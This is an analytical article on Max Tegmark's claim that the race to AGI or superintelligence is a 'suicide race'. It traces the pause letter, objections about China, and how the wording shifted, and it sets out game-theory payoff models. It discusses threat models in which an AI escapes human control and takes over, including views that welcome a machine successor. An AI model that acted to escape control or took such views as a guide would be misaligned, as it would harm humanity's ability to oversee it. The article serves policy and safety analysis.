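# The "suicide race" claim about superintelligence: its argument, its spread and its treatment in the press

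## The pause letter and the objection about China

The "suicide race" claim concerns the competition to build superintelligence, artificial intelligence far beyond human level. Many people call this competition an arms race, especially when they mean the United States and China. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued since April 2023 that it is a suicide race instead, because whoever finishes first will lose control of the result and everyone else will lose with them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit organisation that Tegmark then led, had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. A common objection was that a pause would hand the lead to China, and Tegmark first made his argument in reply.

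### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, including AI research, at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human level across all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary slightly. In a TIME opinion piece, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) required AGI to handle only "most intellectual tasks", but he counted AI development among them, and his argument depends on its inclusion.

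The reason comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark added that once no human had to take part, each doubling of capability might take weeks or hours instead of the years human researchers need, and he cited a forecast that put less than a year between AGI and superintelligence. On that view, a race to AGI is effectively a race to superintelligence. Someone who expects decades between the two has much less reason to treat them as the same race.

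Alignment means making a system's goals fit human interests. Loss of control is when humans can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that acts against their interests. This can happen even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious. Tegmark compares it to the fate of the West African black rhino, which people wiped out not from hatred but because they were cleverer than the rhinos and had other plans for their habitat and horns. He grants that an aligned superintelligence could do enormous good, for instance against disease and poverty, but objects that researchers have no trustworthy plan for aligning or controlling one, and that AI's power is growing faster than their knowledge of how to do so.

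### The institute and its president

Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Volunteers ran the institute in its early years. Its stated mission, on its *About us* page, is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it lists AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology as its concerns. It gives research grants, lobbies in Washington, in Brussels and at the United Nations, and tries to reach the general public. Before 2023 its best-known work was the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017 that thousands of researchers signed, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons.

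The Future of Life Institute has since asked for more than it did in 2023. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026, demanding that AI serve people and not replace them. The institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies.

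Tegmark grew up in Stockholm, took degrees there in economics and physics, and finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994. SCAI's conference biography, *Max TEGMARK* (2025), still listed him as president of the Future of Life Institute in April 2025. The institute's *Our people* page now lists him as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive. The "suicide race" phrase therefore comes from a campaigner who was defending his own organisation's proposal. That has no bearing on whether he is right, but it does explain why the phrase is so short, since he was answering a one-line objection.

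### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on existing systems could continue.

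The institute also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. In the letter, the institute responded, "That point is now."

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the launch for Fortune on 29 March. Besides Musk and Wozniak, he listed Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The text reached social media before the embargo ended,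 and some people added false names to the list. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

Kahn noticed that the letter contained no measure of a model's "power" and no method for verifying a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly addressed these omissions by suggesting a threshold on the amount of computation in a training run. It also conceded that the governance measures the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

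The letter already used the word "race", but in a different sense from the one that soon took over. The institute described "AI labs locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The competitors are companies. The letter names no country and treats governments as regulators. The staff added in their answers that the companies would probably like a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public commitment would relieve this pressure on all of them. People usually call this a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals do. This diagnosis leaves open whether there is anything to win, since firms can cut corners while pursuing a real prize.

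### The response

No laboratory paused. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, said he would not comply and preferred regulation. A spokesperson for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, told Kahn only that the debate was helpful. In late April Tegmark noted that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had agreed. He attributed this to commercial and geopolitical pressure, saying, "No player can pause alone."

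Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, asked Tegmark what he had been trying to achieve. Tegmark answered that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. However, the letter explicitly calls for an immediate pause, and he gave this account of its purpose after that call had failed. He may well have hoped for both a pause and a more open discussion.

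Much of the early criticism of the letter did not concern other countries. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and told his followers that only governments could enforce it, which would set a bad precedent for technologies they did not understand. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the real harms were concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information and natural environments, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton thought the letter fed the hype and would help the companies it was meant to restrain. Bender and Narayanan were in effect denying that the letter focused on the right danger, and anyone who agrees with them will see little relevance in who wins a race to superintelligence.

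### "It will simply benefit China"

The objection that Tegmark put most effort into answering starts from the opposite assumption, that powerful AI matters so much that a country must not be second to get it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave an early and blunt version to the Australian Financial Review on 6 April 2023. He opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", and wanted the industry to meet quickly and agree on guardrails, Fortune reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023).

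In the same interview, Schmidt said that people might be understating the dangers of the technology, that large models showed behaviour nobody understood, and that companies could end up in "a race to the bottom" in which they released products without knowing what they were doing. He therefore agreed with much of the letter's diagnosis, but he considered competition between countries more important than competition between firms.

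American officials made the same argument over the following weeks. TechTarget reported that Senator Mike Rounds spoke of "winning the race for global AI leadership" at a Senate hearing in April and judged a pause the greater risk. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) reported that John Sherman, the chief information officer of the Department of Defense, told a conference on 3 May that if the United States stopped, "potential adversaries overseas" would not. He also suggested that a worldwide halt would be virtually impossible, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). Three weeks later he repeated his argument to intelligence specialists, and C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023) summarised the danger he saw as ceding dominance in AI to China or Russia.

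Worry about rivals can also be a reason to pause. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023), speaking to a Senate subcommittee as head of the research organisation RAND, thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity and prevent theft of their models. If a rival can copy the leader's work, speeding up the leader also speeds up the rival. Matheny's argument assumes that the lead is worth having and concerns whether the United States could keep it, so it needs no premise about loss of control.

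### What the objection takes for granted

The China objection holds only if Chinese developers would carry on while American ones stopped. Tegmark disputes that they would, and told Albergotti that the US–China problem was "overhyped" and a favourite argument of technology lobbyists.

The objection about China also assumes that six months is long enough to change who is in front. The institute's staff denied this in their answers, and Tegmark ridiculed the idea in TIME. Their reply is reasonable for the six-month pause that the letter requested. But the staff had already admitted that the real work would outlast the pause, and since 2025 the institute has sought a prohibition with no end date, which leaves the reply unable to address worries about China.

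Finally, the objection assumes that the country which builds superintelligence first can control it. If so, coming second would be a disaster, and any time China gains is a loss. But if any builder would lose control, the United States gains nothing by arriving before China, and going faster only makes the loss of control happen sooner. China's refusal to stop would still be terrible news, but it would be a reason to work on getting China to stop, not to speed up.

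The institute's staff made this reply before Tegmark used his phrase for it, writing in their answers that among the largest developers nobody "wins" by launching super-powerful and potentially uncontrollable systems. The document is dated 31 March, but the staff revised it as questions came in, so they may have written the passage somewhat later. On 25 April Tegmark expressed the idea memorably in TIME, where he called the competition "probably a suicide race".

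The two sides are partly talking about different things. Sherman was speaking about generative AI and Rounds about American technological dominance, while Tegmark's reply concerns superintelligence. A country can lead in useful systems such as generative AI and profit from them, as it can with aircraft or chips, and Tegmark's argument is compatible with this. The pause proposed in the letter, however, applied to any system more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold far below superintelligence. Only someone who expects the next few generations of models to lead to superintelligence, with no natural stopping place, will see the officials' race and Tegmark's as the same. Tegmark does expect this, for the reasons he took from Good.

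### Arms races and framing

An arms race, in the ordinary sense, is a competition between states for more or better weapons. Each side has a reason to keep racing because the side that gets ahead ends up better off than the side that falls behind. Both may still end up poorer and in more danger than if neither had begun, and people who warn against arms races usually have that in mind. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, recalled the Manhattan Project physicists who cautioned in 1945 that dropping the atomic bomb on Japanese cities would set off an all-out arms race.

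Tegmark uses "arms race" in two senses in one essay. He lists "Don't start an arms race" among the precautions that the industry has ignored, referring to the pressure on everyone to put speed before safety. When he discusses China, he denies that the race to superintelligence is an arms race, meaning that it has no prize. The two views are consistent, but a reader who takes "arms race" to mean any reckless competition will miss what he is denying.

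Framing is choosing a description that settles in advance what counts as winning. For people who describe AI as an arms race, winning means being ahead, so a pause seems to help the other side before anyone has examined it. "Suicide race" is also a frame. Anyone who accepts it has already agreed that reaching the finish means losing and that success requires nobody to reach it.

In his interview with Albergotti, Tegmark compared the racers to drivers heading at full speed towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just over the edge. Many of them believe that when they arrive they will gain enough power to turn round and stop the others behind them. Thick fog hides the edge, so nobody knows where it is. This is a fair description of why someone who expects to win might race, but it assumes that there is a cliff, which those drivers would dispute.

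## How the claim was worded from 2023 to 2025

Tegmark had already used the phrase twelve days before his TIME essay, on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme, in an episode released on 13 April 2023. Much of what he said about the pause concerned companies. He repeated the institute's point about competitive pressure and added that shareholders would replace any chief executive who slowed down alone. He then turned to countries, pointing out that biologists had once held back from experiments that might change the human species and that China had jailed a scientist who took that kind of risk. The Chinese government, he said, had its own fear of losing control. At about this point he said that the competition in AI was not an arms race but a suicide race.

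It is harder to tell how firmly he put it. Listeners recorded the line as an unconditional contrast between the two kinds of race. In *The Case for Halting AI Development*, an automated summary of the episode, the race becomes a suicide race in which everyone loses if anyone loses control of their AI. On that version, a builder who kept control would not have been in a suicide race. But an automated summary is poor evidence for a speaker's exact words, and the TIME essay is the first version whose wording is certain.

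### The sentence in TIME

Tegmark modelled the essay on *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which politicians and journalists ignore an object about to hit the Earth, and he gave each excuse for ignoring AI its own heading. The section on the China objection is headed "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". That heading already contains most of the "suicide race" argument, because a country gains nothing by being hit first.

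Tegmark was responding to people who answer the proposed pause with "But China!" He complained that they talk as if losing control to Chinese minds were scarier than losing it to alien digital minds that don't care about humans. He thus granted that defeat by China would be a real loss, and claimed only that losing control to digital minds would be worse. He then called the race to superintelligence "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'"

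He did not object to all racing. A few lines earlier he had said the pause would help humanity win a different race, between the technology's growing power and the wisdom with which people manage it.

The word "probably" rests on Tegmark's own judgement that researchers had no trustworthy plan for aligning a superintelligence and were falling further behind. The best-known figure in his essay is that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, which is alarming but too low to support "probably".

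### Earlier uses of the phrase

Katja Grace, the AI Impacts researcher whose survey produced that number, had used the phrase before Tegmark did. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) has a section headed "The suicide race". She was answering colleagues who shared her worry about extinction but thought it hopeless or harmful to slow AI down, partly because someone less careful would then build advanced AI first.

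Grace's suicide race is a toy game for two players. In an ordinary arms race, whoever builds more weapons takes the other's goods, but in the suicide race everything is destroyed if either player builds. Someone who believes that powerful misaligned AI means near-certain death therefore has no reason to race, whatever others are doing. Grace then writes, "But few people are that pessimistic," and goes on to a milder game, the "safety-or-suicide race", in which building only might destroy everything and a lucky builder can still win. So Grace used the phrase for an extreme case that she contrasted with a more realistic one, while Tegmark used it to describe the real world.

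It is unclear whether he took the phrase from her. His essay in TIME links to her survey on the AI Impacts website, where her post also appears, so he knew some of the group's work, but nothing shows that he had read the post. "Suicide race" is also a fairly obvious reply to "arms race", and they could easily have arrived at it separately.

At the end of May 2023 Grace made her case to a general audience in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay for TIME, this time without the phrase. In a classic arms race, she wrote, a party could always in theory get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", which "can make rushing the losing move". Whether it does depends on several things:

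- how much safety people gain by going slower
- how far one side's safety work protects the other
- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster
- how the danger grows as more parties speed up
- how others respond

She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by walking carefully, but one person reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might be about to sprint.

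The two TIME essays, published five weeks apart, reach similar conclusions, but Grace's is much easier to defend because she claims less. She also notes, as Tegmark's sentence does not, that the payoffs for a single player can differ from those for society. Researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, even if hardly anyone else should. In her thin-ice analogy, players can still reach the riches. A later LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Grace with having made the game-theoretic point in several posts over the years.

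Grace was still arguing in 2026 that AI is not an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) observed that people reply to this claim by saying that the companies are plainly racing. She answered that what people are doing is a separate question from what would benefit them, since a room full of people playing chess is not a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. She proposed a new image, of cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or soldiers. Tegmark's phrase has an advantage here, because he accepts that there is a race and disputes only what lies at the end of it.

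At least one philosopher in the 1980s had already described the nuclear arms race as a form of mass suicide, though not with the phrase "suicide race". Tegmark cites no such writing when he uses the phrase, and no link can be shown. He does use nuclear imagery, however. The Fridman interview turned to nuclear winter near the end, and in 2024 he explained the phrase with a line from *WarGames*, in which a military computer works through nuclear war and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

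The nuclear comparison is imperfect, however. The United States and the Soviet Union both finished building the bomb and survived, because the danger lay in using it, whereas Tegmark claims that finishing superintelligence is itself the disaster. A reader commenting on his 2024 essay quoted a closer precedent, Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*. A character predicts that the nuclear race will end in a contest of strategic computers, each demanding to grow and pushing parliaments aside because debate takes time, until people are pawns in a game between two machines.

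### Autumn 2024: the entente, Lisbon and the "Manhattan Project"

By October 2024 Tegmark was arguing against a different opponent, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had endorsed what he and RAND call the "entente" strategy. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with other countries in return for their support, until its rivals found it better to accept the bargain than to compete. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand.

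Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars*. He took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI, and warned that if the United States fights China in such a race, "the only winners will be machines". He argued that if the West pursued the entente, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety. He called the result a suicide race, in which both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. His reason was that people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to align or control it.

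Tegmark's reading of Amodei is fair up to a point, since a plan to get ahead by scaling is a plan to race. But Amodei wrote "powerful AI", not AGI, and asked for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". He also wanted to slow the other side down by denying it chips. If China fell far enough behind, the coalition would have less reason to hurry, and the charge of a suicide race would fit that part of the plan less well. Tegmark would have to reply that China would respond by trying harder, which he asserts without much argument.

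On 11 November Tegmark appeared on the opening night of Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, asked how America should respond to China's progress in AI. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, Tegmark answered that the two countries were in a suicide race, not an arms race. He said the first to reach AGI "is going to lose control to this future machine species" and would "ruin it for everyone".

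This is his most concrete version, because he says who loses first and how. It is also his bluntest, with "is going to" in place of the 2023 essay's "probably". Yet in the same conversation he predicted that the race would never be finished. He said that both governments like their power and that neither would let one of its own companies lose control of AGI. He expected each to impose safety standards independently, and then both to press the rest of the world into a moratorium treaty until somebody had solved the control problem.

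Nine days later, Tegmark responded to a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. He had needed to argue that Amodei's strategy amounted to a race, but the commission used the word itself. In a statement for the institute, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) answered: "An AGI race is a suicide race."

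The rest of the statement is equally unqualified. He accused the commission's report of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, and said the world's top experts agree that there is no way to predict or control such a system. As evidence he cited the 2023 declaration in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leading researchers to warn, in his words, that AGI could cause human extinction. The text they signed, which Grace had quoted in TIME, is a call to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention AGI or call the technology uncontrollable. Tegmark had attacked the entente strategy of one signatory, the head of Anthropic, the month before. The signatories evidently believe that there is a serious risk, but not that building AGI is certain suicide.

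The Future of Life Institute then sent the core of the statement to more than 43,000 subscribers in its newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, below a line from the film *Oppenheimer* about starting a chain reaction that destroys the world. The newsletter also included a post in which Tegmark called AGI so uncontrollable that China would not want it either.

Tegmark proposes tool AI as the alternative to the race, and defines it as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He counts self-driving cars, drug discovery and today's military AI as examples, and wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with them under binding national safety standards, like those for medicines and aircraft. Low-risk tools would face little regulation, while dangerous ones would have to meet quantitative standards. He notes that regulators expect a jet engine's failure rate to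 be below 0.0001 per cent per hour. Companies could not deploy AGI for now, because nobody knows how to control it, and for systems that might escape control the rules would cover development as well. A company that learned to control AGI could sell it. The United States and China would each adopt such rules for their own protection, as they did with drugs, and later harmonise them and press other countries to follow. Tegmark thinks this would leave both far richer than either could become by dominating the other. The plan is less permissive than it sounds, because tool AI is controllable by definition and the difficulty lies in showing that a system qualifies. The standard amounts to a ban on AGI until someone finds a method for estimating the failure rate of a system cleverer than its examiners, and no one has one yet.

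### Aguirre's version

In March 2025 Aguirre, Tegmark's co-founder at the institute, published *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), a book-length case for the same policy. He made the claim in the executive summary without using the phrase "suicide race". He described an unchecked race driven by the economic incentives of a few huge technology companies, and wrote that if it continues much longer "there is an inevitable winner: AI itself".

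Aguirre's racers are mainly firms, as in the pause letter. Nations join later because they feel compelled to, and he says their fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage "creates a classic arms race dynamic". This does not really contradict Tegmark's denial that it is an arms race, because Aguirre is describing what fear makes governments do, and he thinks the fear is mistaken because AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. Grace makes the same distinction between racing and having a reason to race.

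By the machine winning, Tegmark meant in Lisbon that its builder loses control of it. Aguirre means that AI wins as a "faster, smarter, cheaper alternative to people", first in the economy, then in decisions, and eventually in control of civilisation. He adds that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and that a superhuman AI might treat people well, though the future would still belong to it.

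| Date | Statement | Who is racing | For what | Who wins or loses | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2023 | Fridman podcast, as summarised in *The Case for Halting AI Development* | Firms, then countries | Advanced AI | Everyone loses | Perhaps conditional on someone losing control |
| 25 April 2023 | Tegmark, TIME | "Us" and "them", the United States and China | Superintelligence | Only "it" wins | "Probably" |
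| October 2024 | *The Hopium Wars* | A US-led coalition and China | AGI | Both sides lose; only machines win | None on the claim; "probably" in the supporting argument |
| 11 November 2024 | Lisbon stage, reported by Web Summit | The United States and China | AGI | Whoever is first loses control and ruins it for everyone | None |
| 20 November 2024 | Tegmark, institute statement | The United States against China | AGI | The builder gains no power | None on the claim; the outcome is "almost inevitable" |
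| 5 March 2025 | Aguirre, executive summary | Firms, with nations following | AGI and superintelligence | AI itself wins | "If this race continues much longer", then "inevitable" |

The pause letter was addressed to laboratories, so it described a race between them. Tegmark wrote about a race between countries once critics brought up China. A government can force companies to stop racing, but no higher authority can force governments to stop. Tegmark therefore has to show that each government would choose to stop once it understood the situation.

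### The loss of "probably"

Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 60 per cent can agree with the sentence in TIME but not with the statement of November 2024. On their view, the first builder has a 40 per cent chance of keeping control of the most powerful technology ever made, and some governments would take that gamble, particularly if they expected a rival to take it otherwise. A speaker who says without qualification that an AGI race is a suicide race has to think loss of control is close to certain, or at least so likely that no prize could make up for it. Grace drew the same distinction when she separated the suicide race from the safety-or-suicide race.

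Tegmark's supporting arguments kept their qualifiers. In *The Hopium Wars* he says that the date of AGI is irrelevant and that his argument is "simply that it will probably happen before the alignment/control problem is solved". Elsewhere in the essay he calls a solution in time "highly unlikely" and says that scaling quickly is "overwhelmingly likely" to produce AGI first. He therefore states the conclusion more firmly than his premises allow. If the odds really are overwhelming, the difference hardly matters, and readers do not expect a slogan to state its uncertainty. But readers who do not already share his estimate cannot tell from the slogan that it rests on one.

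Tegmark's description of the control problem shifted in a similar way. In October he described AGI as something that "we do not know how to control", though companies might learn. In November he called the intelligence that would follow "inherently uncontrollable", although the same paragraph refers to "unsolved technical problems of control and alignment". His policy fits an unsolved problem, because waiting could then help and tool AI is a sensible way to spend the time. If the intelligence is inherently uncontrollable, waiting achieves nothing and the pause ought to be permanent.

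### The nearer finish line

In 2023 the claim was about a race to superintelligence, but from October 2024 it was about a race to AGI. The new wording was much closer to what companies say they are building. It also put the end of the race nearer, since Tegmark could cite forecasts of AGI by 2027. But it made the claim harder to defend, because a machine that only equals humans might be containable, at least for a while, whereas one far beyond human ability that its makers cannot align is an obvious danger.

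Tegmark uses Good's argument to get from AGI to superintelligence. He says in the November statement that any system better than humans at general cognition would also be better at AI research and could improve itself "at a terrifying rate". This definition is a little stronger than October's, which required only at least human level, and it makes self-improvement easier to argue for. On stage in Lisbon he left out the self-improvement step, so that AGI itself became the "machine species". Listeners who did not know Good's argument would have had trouble seeing why a human-level system should take over.

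Tegmark also took back a concession he had made in the TIME essay, that even before superintelligence, AGI could "of course bring enormous wealth and power to select individuals, companies and governments." Eighteen months later he called the idea that AGI would give its creator power a "false hope." The two statements are compatible only if the interval between AGI and superintelligence is too short for the wealth and power to matter much. He does expect it to be short, but the whole claim now depends on that. If the interval lasted ten years, the first country to reach AGI would have ten years of superiority before any disaster, and a government that thinks in electoral terms might well consider that a win.

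### A winner, or none

The claims that the machine wins and that everyone loses both appear from 2023, so the second did not replace the first in 2024. The essay in which only "it" wins ends with a cliff, and falling off the cliff "benefits nobody". *The Hopium Wars* has machines winning in one line and both parties losing massively a little later. Tegmark can say both because he doubts that the machine would be much of a winner. In TIME he expected that a superintelligence people stumbled into would lack anything like human consciousness, so it would take everything without enjoying any of it.

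The choice of wording still matters because some people, whom Tegmark discusses in the 2024 essay, would be glad to see the machine win. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked why the smartest should not become powerful, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement known as e/acc, professes no particular loyalty to biological life. They can accept every factual part of the claim, including the loss of control, and welcome the result as the next stage of evolution. The phrase "everyone loses" is an objection to their view, unlike "the only winners will be machines", but it assumes that only human losses count, which they dispute. Tegmark replies that they would lose a global referendum on the question, and he is very probably right.

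## What the claim says about winning and losing

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defined a suicide race by contrast with an arms race. He argued that an arms race leaves the winner in a better position than the loser, while in a suicide race "both parties lose massively" as soon as one of them finishes. He called this a point of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, but he did not set out a formal game.

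Both descriptions can be true of the same race. The first compares the winner with the loser, and the second compares both sides with their positions before the race, so a race might ruin both and still leave the winner slightly better off than the loser. A government, however, has to compare racing with holding back, given what its rival is likely to do, and the definition alone does not settle which would leave it better off.

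### A game with two countries

In the game below, two countries each choose whether to race or to hold back. The game is an illustration with invented numbers and is not Tegmark's, although *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a very similar one.

- If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0.
- If one finishes first and keeps control of what it has built, it gains V and its rival loses L.
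- If the country that finishes first loses control, both lose D. The probability of this is p.
- If both race, each finishes first half the time.

A country that races alone can therefore expect (1 − p)V − pD, while the one that holds back can expect −(1 − p)L − pD. If both race, each can expect (1 − p)(V − L)/2 − pD.

Suppose V and L are both 10 and D is 100, so losing control is ten times as bad as losing to the rival. Racing against a rival who holds back is then worthwhile only if p is below V/(V + D), which is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The table gives one country's expected result for several values of p.

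| | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 20% if one races, 40% if both do | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | +4.5 | −12 | −12 | −100 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −14.5 | −28 | −28 | −100 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 | −40 | −100 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Holding back is always best | Holding back is never worse |

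At 5 per cent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up at −5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is usually what people mean when they say that nobody can risk stopping. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out that view as a table of payoffs in order to dispute it. They warn readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, not the numbers, and the order alone does determine which game the countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement to stop, so somebody would have to enforce it.

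At 20 per cent the order changes. Racing alone now yields −12, so neither country wants to race if the other has stopped. But if the rival races, racing yields −20 and stopping yields −28. The chance of disaster is the same either way, and racing gives the country an even chance of winning if the superintelligence stays under control. This is an assurance game, which other writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both racing or neither racing, and both countries prefer the second. It also fits both of Tegmark's descriptions, because a lone racer is better off than its rival and both expect to lose heavily.

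Some of the people in the race describe their own preferences in this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recalls that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. A chief executive risks nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did, as long as they show no sign of doing so. Still, the preference he states differs from that of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who would want to continue even if everyone else stopped.

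### What fear of the rival changes

The 9 per cent threshold does not depend on L, which is how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival who has stopped is not going to win. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point against Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AGI. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that people worried about safety see building AGI and firing it as the same act. A country that stopped would, he argued, have nothing to strike back with if its rival secretly built AGI and kept control of it. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

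In the game, a threshold of 50 per cent is right only for someone who thinks winning would be as good as doom would be bad. That view is unusual but possible. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might expect to live more or less for ever after a rapid win and to die without one. The threshold is far lower for anyone who thinks doom would be much worse than winning would be good.

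Ash's worry about a secret project still matters, because it affects how much a country has to trust its rival before it stops. At p = 20 per cent, a country that holds back gains 12 compared with racing if its rival also holds back, and loses 8 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If it regards defeat as no better than loss of control, so that L is 100, it needs to be about 79 per cent sure that the rival will hold back. At p = 10 per cent, with L back at 10, it needs to be 90 per cent sure. All three cases are still assurance games, but a government that is only 75 per cent sure of its rival would race in the last two.

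### Agreement or abstention

A reader commenting on the essay objected to the line Tegmark had borrowed from *WarGames*, writing, "The only winning move is 'agreement', not 'not to play'." The reader doubted that so many parties would agree easily, given how badly treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate had gone, and wanted a better way of making treaties.

The reader is right when the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, because a country that refuses to play while its rival races gets −28, the worst figure in the column. The good outcome needs both countries to stop. The objection applies even to the pure suicide race, in which loss of control is certain. Holding back never makes a country worse off in that case, but it does not save the country from a rival that races, since both lose 100 whichever of them finishes.

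A country has reason to stop alone only if its own racing adds enough to the danger. Suppose that two countries in a close race both cut corners, so that p rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Both racing then yields −40, and holding back is best whatever the rival does. Tegmark makes part of this argument when he says that competition virtually guarantees corner-cutting on both sides. But he does not say how much danger this adds, and the conclusion depends on that. With these numbers, holding back against a rival that races is better only if joining the race would push the risk above 28 per cent. If the government thinks that defeat is as bad as loss of control, no increase in risk short of certain disaster gives it reason to stop.

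Extra danger from competition can also produce a less comfortable game, which game theorists call chicken. If p is 5 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two, a country that races alone still gains 4.5, but if both race, each loses 20, which is worse than the 14.5 a country loses by giving way. Each country then wants the other to stop, and the advantage goes to whichever can convince the other that it will never back down.

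Tegmark's tool AI plan depends on which of these games describes the real situation, because the plan has each country rule out AGI by its own standards before the two cooperate. That order makes sense if holding back is best whatever the other side does. In the assurance game, a government acting in its own interest would ban AGI only if it expected its rival to do the same, so much depends on what China would do. Tegmark wants the two countries to cooperate eventually, so the reader's objection is stronger against his slogan than against his plan.

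### Models in which somebody has to win

The best-known formal model of an AI race doesn't directly help here, because no team in it can decline to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's level of care. If it doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everybody.

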